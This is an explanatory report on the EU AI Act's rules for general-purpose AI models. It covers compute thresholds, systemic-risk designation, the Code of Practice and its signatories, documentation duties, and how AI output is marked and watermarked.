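# The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, and how they overlap with national safety testing

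## Background: a law about AI models and institutes that test them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Chapter V sets binding rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break those rules. The United Kingdom and the United States have no comparable law, but they run institutes that test many of the same models with the developers' agreement. A single model can therefore be covered by the European law and undergo voluntary testing by British and American officials at the same time.

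### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act regulates models separately from the products that run on them. Suppose a company in California trains a language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to write and answer questions. The company puts the model into its own chatbot, which people in the EU can use on a website. It also sells other firms access to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A software firm in Lyon buys that access and uses it to build a tool that helps insurers sort claims.

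The language model is the general-purpose AI model. Under the legal definition in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*, such a model must be general enough to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and to go into many different products. The chatbot and the claims tool are AI systems, which infer outputs such as text, recommendations or decisions from the input they receive.

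The Californian company is the model's provider because it developed the model and supplies it in the EU under its own name, regardless of whether it charges money or where its offices are. It would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to do the training, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The firm in Lyon is the provider of the claims tool and a downstream provider in relation to the model. Under the Act, a company that builds a product on its own model is also a downstream provider, so the Californian company is one with respect to its chatbot.

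Placing a model on the market triggers most of the duties. A provider does this when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include opening an API, uploading the model for download, copying it onto a customer's computers, and offering a chatbot or phone app that runs on it. If the Californian company opens its chatbot to Europeans in March and its API in May, it has placed the model on the market in March.

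From then on the company has two sets of duties. For the model, it must, among other things, publish a summary of the content used in training. For the chatbot, it must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Lyon firm has duties only for its claims tool, unless it retrains the model on a large scale. It can hardly meet those duties without knowing what the model can and cannot do, so the Act requires the model's provider to give it information about the model.

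### From "foundation models" to two tiers of duty

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, sorted AI by what people use it for, which fitted models with no fixed use badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators when the draft was already well on its way through the legislature (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

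The European Parliament reacted first. In May 2023 two of its committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for a draft with special rules for general-purpose AI and for "foundation models like GPT", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports that the draft defined a foundation model by its broad training data, its "generality of output" and its adaptability to many tasks. Providers of these models would have had to assess and reduce risks, meet design, information and environmental requirements, and register in an EU database. Providers of models that generate content would also have had to disclose that the content was machine-generated, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training, according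 to SCL's *MEP committees adopt draft negotiating mandate for AI Act*.

On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's approach, and the talks stalled. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* describes the governments' alternative as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators broke the deadlock by setting stricter rules for "high-impact" models and lighter ones for the rest. On 9 December 2023 the Commission announced a provisional agreement, which also created a European AI Office to supervise the new rules (Orrick, 2023).

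The final text speaks of "general-purpose AI models" where Parliament had written "foundation models", though the idea of generality carried over. The duties come in two tiers, which the European Commission sets out in its questions and answers on the guidelines. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give downstream providers the information they need;
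- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it has its seat elsewhere.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The second tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. The open-source exemption does not apply in this tier.

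The Act kept parts of the 2023 draft. It still requires a summary of training data, which now covers all training content and not just copyrighted works. The duty to disclose machine-made content moved to the rules for AI systems. The Code of Practice probably reflects the governments' preference for codes of conduct, although binding duties now back the voluntary text.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

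During the year in between, companies had legal duties that nobody could yet enforce. The European Commission's guidelines state that the duties still applied, and they asked any provider then training a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, says that these dialogues remain the Office's preferred first step and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". However, the Office can now use formal powers if dialogue fails to settle a matter.

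Because of the 2027 date, two models from the same company can be subject to different rules in late 2026. A model that reached the EU market in June 2025 will still be in its transition period, which does not cover a successor that followed in September 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which deadline applies to each model and to record their reasoning. The European Commission does not require providers to retrain the older models, or make them "unlearn" data, where this is impossible or where records of the training data no longer exist, as long as providers disclose and justify the gap.

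In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, to December 2027 at the earliest. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date their enforcement starts, as the law firm Cooley explains.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets goals for providers but leaves much of the method open. For instance, it requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify which tests would be enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting over three rounds of consultation. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and the member states.

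The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The first includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers matters such as how a company's web crawlers should respect rightsholders' wishes. The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A different code with a similar name covers the marking of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed that code by August 2026, but signing it does not affect the duties in Chapter V of the Act.

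Signing the Code has some legal effect, but less than the attention around it suggests. The Code creates no new duties, and following it is not definitive proof that a company complies with the Act, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The Code is a stopgap until harmonised standards exist. These are technical standards that European bodies draw up to accompany EU laws, and they would carry more weight because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

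When a company has signed the Code, the Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. The Commission warns that such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefits for those it leaves out. It can also withdraw altogether at any time. The Commission could make the Code less optional by approving it through a further legal act that gives it "general validity" across the EU.

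Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list of signatories, dated 1 August 2025, had 26 names. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The page does not record departures, so the shorter list may reflect mergers or closures as much as decisions to withdraw.

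xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has signed nothing. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication, as Khayat recounts in *AI Act*, and it was still missing from the list more than a year later. So were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers of openly downloadable models. All of these companies owe the same duties as the signatories for any model they place on the EU market. The Commission's own summary is that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, which is fair, though the exceptions are large companies.

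### The AI Office and the national institutes

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The Office is the only enforcer for general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most AI systems. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose remit includes model testing, according to the notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Downstream providers, such as the firm in Lyon, can use a dedicated channel to report a model provider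 they believe is breaking the rules.

The national institutes are also government bodies, but their work depends on companies' agreement. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can order a company to hand over a model or fine it for declining. In June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models to a voluntary US government review while the White House urged Meta to join them, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). At the end of September Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Meta has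 accepted voluntary commitments in the United States after refusing them in the EU, but only the EU has a law that applies to it whether or not it signs. The AI Office represents the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the British and American institutes helped to found in November 2024.

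## Which models and which companies the law covers

The Commission sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (operations on decimal numbers). A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that generates language, images or video will usually count as a general-purpose AI model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Both thresholds have exceptions for models above and below them, so a company may need to consider more than compute to determine its duties.

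### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can handle many tasks and can be built into many products, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data without human labels, only as an example of how a developer might train such a model. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

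The Act's definition doesn't specify how general a model must be. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, are a little more concrete. Under them, a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The European Commission's guidelines set a simpler rule, under which a model should count if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or make images or video from text.

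To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates also show why parameter count alone would be a poor guide. A model with only 600 million parameters came out above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion training tokens, came out below. The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent what the Act should cover.

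The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and is ten times over the threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The Commission treats a model that composes songs from lyrics the same way. A chess or weather model does not meet the criterion, however much compute went into it, because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model below 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can, unusually, handle a wide range of tasks.

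When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this scale and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral make some of the best-known ones, and The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names all five as companies whose models fall under the new rules.

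The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the long phase that builds its general abilities, and treats all the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. A further-trained version of an older model in the transition period therefore has the same deadline as the original, but a successor from a new pre-training run does not.

### The presumption of systemic risk

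Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The risk must be specific to such capabilities, able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and significant for the EU market. Its significance can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples: a model could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or its developers could lose control of it when it acts autonomously.

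The meaning of "most advanced" changes as models improve, and the Commission does not tie it to any fixed level of ability. With only that standard, a company would have to guess whether a model it has not yet trained will meet it. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

For many language models, a provider can estimate the figure with one multiplication:

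**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from the work a model does on each token. It performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

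- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the line.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it.

The 70-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. The 405-billion-parameter model gets there after about 4 trillion.

Providers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts any method whose result the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. Both examples are too far from the threshold for this margin to matter, but a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ could actually have exceeded it.

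The multiplication covers only training on the tokens it counts, but providers must generally include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities in the legal total. This includes later fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks or behaviour. If a company uses a model to generate private training data, it must also count the compute used to do so. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate "reward models" that score answers.

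It may also leave out the original training of a "parent" model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This omission is sizeable because a distilled model can gain much of its parent's ability while its own total stays far below the threshold.

### Notification, objection and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers normally learn this in advance, because they reserve computing capacity long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would have had to notify the Commission before training started. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the model's compute, because later training could take it past the threshold.

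In the notification, providers give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. They file it through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can itself classify an unreported model and fine the provider for failing to report it.

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can argue so in the notification, but it bears the burden of proof. The main way to succeed is to show that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so an objection should be easier at 1.1 ×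 10²⁵ than at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

A company cannot escape classification by promising safeguards such as filters on dangerous answers, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present and the filter as one way of meeting the duty to reduce it. Objecting to the classification does not suspend the extra duties. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission shows the company a draft decision and lets it respond. If the Commission accepts the objection, the extra duties end when the company is told, but the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

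The Commission can also designate models that the presumption doesn't cover, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria include test results, the number of users, how well the model scales and its access to tools. A widely used model could therefore qualify even if it was trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal.

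This route is still new. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

The firm in Lyon that built a claims tool on a Californian company's model becomes a model provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

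For the 405-billion-parameter model, the limit is a third of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵. To reach it, by the same formula, the firm would have to train the whole model on 5.2 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of insurance documents would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the limit today and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

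The limit drops if the firm neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it. The firm must then use a third of the relevant general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's actual compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than sixty times the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²². Companies that plan heavy retraining therefore have good reason to ask the original provider for the original compute figure.

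A company whose changes to a model exceed the threshold must document those changes. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The developer is normally the model's provider under the Act, even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. But if the developer clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead and takes on the provider's duties.

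### Open-source models and providers outside the EU

Some providers give their models away, including the weights, which are the learned parameters that anyone needs to run or change a model. They may qualify for an exemption from three duties:

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- to prepare information for downstream providers;
- to appoint a representative in the EU.

The law makes this exception because an open release already reveals much of what the documents would contain. The release may not reveal where the training data came from, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Of the two worked examples, only the 70-billion-parameter model could qualify, because the other is presumed to carry systemic risk. The Commission adds that providers of the most capable open models may have to assess and reduce risks before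 release, because users can more easily remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Many models that people call open would not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It may require credit to the author, and it may restrict uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and do not discriminate.

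To qualify for the exemption, the provider must not make money from access to the model. Charging a fee for commercial use rules out the exemption, as does offering the model only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also rules it out, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. The provider may sell optional support.

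Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative before they place a model on the market. The representative can file documents with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. The Californian company would be exempt from this duty only if its model met all the open-source conditions and did not present systemic risk. A non-EU company that becomes a provider through large-scale retraining needs a representative on the same terms.

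### Does compute still measure risk?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to produce the same abilities with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2024 would take 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 3 × 10²³, in December 2026. Some seven months later they would take less than 10²³, the indicative threshold for being a general-purpose model at all. The rate is an average and will not hold for every skill, but even a much slower one would bring models with the same abilities below a fixed threshold within a few years.

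Whether this is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. The legal definition compares a model with the best of its time, so a model that matches a 2024 model using less training compute has no high-impact capabilities in 2026. But the harm a model can do depends less on how it compares with others. If a 2024 model could help someone develop a biological weapon, a later model with the same skill can still do so, unless society has improved its defences. The presumption would not cover the later model if its training compute were below the threshold.

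Evidence from one leading developer suggests that the threshold could fail even by the relative standard. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models may still be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but by less than a factor of ten. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Such estimates are therefore a weak check on what providers report.

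Governments have mostly pushed to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted this to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Their case has become stronger in one respect. In April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and many of them will be well short of the frontier. But Anthropic's figures imply that if the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, most of the company's 2026 models would escape the presumption, including frontier models. Lowering the threshold would bring in many models that nobody considers especially dangerous, so no single number correctly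 separates those models from the frontier ones.

There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold. A company can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, which makes early notification possible. Compute reflects both model size and the amount of data, and a small firm can check it without specialist evaluators. The threshold also spares most small firms the heavier duties, since a training run of 10²⁵ floating-point operations cost tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate the European Commission cited in early 2025. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

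The threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and wrongly including a model is easier to correct than missing one. A provider whose model is wrongly included knows this and has a strong reason to object. A model below the threshold legally carries systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models, but the Commission's guidelines do not require its provider to notify until the model crosses a compute threshold. Until then, the AI Office or the scientific panel would have to identify it. Keeping 10²⁵ as an early warning therefore makes sense only if someone also tests the models below it, or if the Commission adds a measure of ability.

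Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a legal measure it drafts itself, without reopening the whole law.

So far the Commission has mostly discussed updating the compute threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states that September. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 chiefly concerned other matters, including two new prohibitions and further powers for the AI Office (*The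 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026, so it remains at 10²⁵.

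## Transparency: documentation, information for developers and marking of output

Article 53 of the Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to have documentation ready that explains the model to the authorities and to the firms that build on it. Article 50 protects the public by requiring that people be told when they are dealing with a machine and that AI-generated content be marked or labelled. Article 50 applies to AI systems, so it covers a model's maker only if the company also offers an AI system of its own.

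### Documentation for the authorities

*Article 53*(1)(a), in the European Commission's online edition, requires every provider to write technical documentation of its model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. *Annex XI* of the Act requires this documentation to cover at least the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, how the provider designed and trained it, what data the provider used, how much computation the training took and how much energy the model consumes. The level of detail may vary with the model's "size and risk profile". Providers of models with systemic risk must add their test methods and results, and describe any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

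The annex gives no guidance on length. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns the annex's list into a Model Documentation Form, with recommended lengths for most of the written answers, such as 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process. Five fields on data, with a combined recommended length of 1,400 words, cover how the provider obtained and cleaned the data, what the data contain, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias. Companies that have signed this chapter of the Code may use another layout if it contains the same information.

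The Form also has fields for figures, which are more precise for the AI Office than for anyone else. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the entries would look like this:

| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | – |
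| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| Training time | number of days | a range, such as 3–6 months | – |
| Training energy | megawatt-hours | megawatt-hours | – |

Energy use is the hardest of these to measure. A provider that rents its chips may lack the data for an estimate, and can then enter "N/A" and state what is missing. The electricity a model uses in service depends on many things besides the model, so the provider reports only how many operations a sample task takes, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The Commission can prescribe measurement methods. Unless it does, each provider describes its own method, so two companies' energy figures may not be comparable.

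The documentation must be complete on the day the model reaches the EU market. Signatories update it when something relevant changes, including when they release a new version of the same model, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's market date. They file the documentation only if the AI Office requests it. The Office must give a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities make requests through the Office, mainly when checking a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model. A provider's documentation could therefore go unread for years, and authorities would find errors in it only if they had some other reason to look.

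The Form also has no field for test results, although Article 53(1)(a) says that the documentation includes the results of the model's evaluation. The Code covers these results in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider of a smaller model that only filled in the Form would therefore have a good record of how it built the model, but no record of how well the model works.

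### Information for companies that build on a model

Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to supply information about a model to companies that intend to build it into an AI system. The information must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum list in *Annex XII* (European Commission online edition) is more practical than the list for authorities. It includes the tasks the model suits, the provider's rules on acceptable use, how the model works with other software, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

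The Lyon firm whose tool sorts insurance claims needs to know the model's maximum input before it designs anything, because the tool will miss part of any claim file that is longer. If the firm adapts the tool to rank job applicants, it will be making hiring software, which counts as high-risk. From December 2027, the firm will have to show that this product is accurate enough and that it has dealt with bias. It can test the finished product, but it can't inspect the model's training data.

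The Form helps only partly. Signatories must give downstream providers the broad categories of training data and an outline of how they cleaned the data. The fields on bias detection and training compute are for the authorities only, although a firm planning heavy retraining needs the compute figure to work out whether it will become a model provider itself. Annex XII lists the parameter count, but the Form reduces it to a range, and the top range covers everything above a trillion.

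The firm has to request any other information. Signatories to the Code commit to answering within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the firm needs the information to understand the model or to comply with the Act. They may withhold trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline, and Meta and xAI have not signed this chapter of the Code, so their customers have a legal right to the information but no promise of an answer within 14 days.

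### Why most of it stays confidential

The public has no right to see either set of documents. Providers must separately publish a summary of their training content, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing more.

This makes the documentation duties hard for outsiders to judge. A researcher who wants to compare the energy use of two models must rely on whatever the companies volunteer. Outsiders also can't tell whether a provider's answers are thorough, or whether the AI Office is right to accept them. The AI Office is the main check on careless providers, and it sees the documents only when it asks for them.

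Keeping documentation confidential is meant to protect trade secrets and security. A company's methods for selecting data and its reasons for choosing one training method over another are among its most valuable knowledge, and a rival could use a full account to copy its work. A downstream provider may also be a rival, since model developers can buy access to each other's models. Details of data filters could also help someone get harmful material past them. The Act therefore requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. Companies may also write more frankly if they know that competitors won't read the documentation.

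These are good reasons to protect the written explanations of design and data, but they are weaker for rough figures. The Form already contains coarse versions of several figures for national authorities, and publishing those would reveal little. The Commission can change the contents of Annexes XI and XII on its own, but making the documents public would probably require legislators to amend Article 53.

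### What the public must be told

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The Californian company that trained the model used in the Lyon firm's tool has duties under Article 50 because it also runs a chatbot. It may fulfil some of them by building output marking into the model. A company that supplies only the model may do the same to help its customers, and the Commission encourages this. If the model carries systemic risk, such marking can count towards the duty to reduce that risk. Open-source products are not exempt from Article 50, but an open model that is not itself an AI system falls outside it.

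The provider of a system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI by the time the exchange begins. The insurer's staff can use the claims tool without notifying policyholders, who never deal with it. If the Lyon firm adds a chat window for policyholders, it must tell them they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains that a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague name such as "assist". The provider can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, which might be true of a coding assistant for professional programmers. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must disclose that they are machines and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider often can't know whom its agent will contact, so it should design the agent to identify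 itself whenever it may be dealing with a human.

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read, and make sure people have a way to detect the mark. The Commission excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages that only other machines will process. Standard editing, such as spell-checking, is also exempt. The Lyon firm need not mark the word "urgent" on a file, but if its tool writes letters to policyholders, it must mark the letters. The firm may rely on marking that the model's provider has built in, but it remains responsible for showing that the marking meets the legal standard, so it also needs to learn from the provider how the marking works.

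Deployers, the Act's term for organisations and professionals that use an AI system, must label deepfakes. These are generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A deepfake need not be intended to deceive, so a digitally rejuvenated actor can count. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer can't rely only on the provider's hidden mark. In evidently artistic or satirical works, the disclosure may be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deployers of emotion-recognition systems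 must tell the people exposed to them that the systems are in use.

The labelling duty has a large gap because it does not apply to private individuals acting for personal reasons, even if they post a deepfake on social media. A platform that only passes the content on isn't a deployer either, though the Commission urges platforms to preserve existing marks and other laws may require more of them. When a private person's fake spreads online, the hidden mark may be the only sign of its origin the Act provides for.

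### How marking works and where it fails

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating that an AI system made or altered the content. The provider signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed it since. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where content came from. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers it the only existing technology that meets the description in the EU's code on marking. Signatures make a record hard to forge, but it can still be lost when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads the file, as Mondaq notes. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata.

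A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, software changes the pixels slightly, in a way that a detector can find but people don't notice. Developers design these changes to survive compression and resizing, so a watermark can still identify a picture that has lost its metadata.

A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model picks each token from several plausible candidates. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half. A detector with the key then counts the tokens from the favoured halves to check for the watermark.

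Suppose favoured tokens make up 60% of marked text and 50% of ordinary text. A 50-token passage would then contain, on average, 30 favoured tokens if it is marked and 25 if it is not, but ordinary text reaches 30 by chance about one time in ten. With 200 tokens, the averages are 120 and 100, and ordinary text reaches 120 only about three times in a thousand. Even so, a detector that flags passages at 120 would wrongly flag about 3,000 in a million human-written passages of that length. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, because a replacement word has only an even chance of being favoured.

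A provider can also keep fingerprints or logs of everything its system generates and compare a suspicious text with them. This needs no hidden signal, but someone has to maintain the database, and it covers only that provider's output.

The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and no technique yet meets all four criteria. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes robust solutions as still limited, particularly for text, and adds that high cost alone does not excuse a provider. A valid mark is good evidence that an AI system produced the content, but a missing mark is hardly evidence that one didn't, because the file may have lost its mark or someone may have run a downloaded open model with software that never added one. Marking will therefore help most with content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin.

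### The marking code and the December deadline

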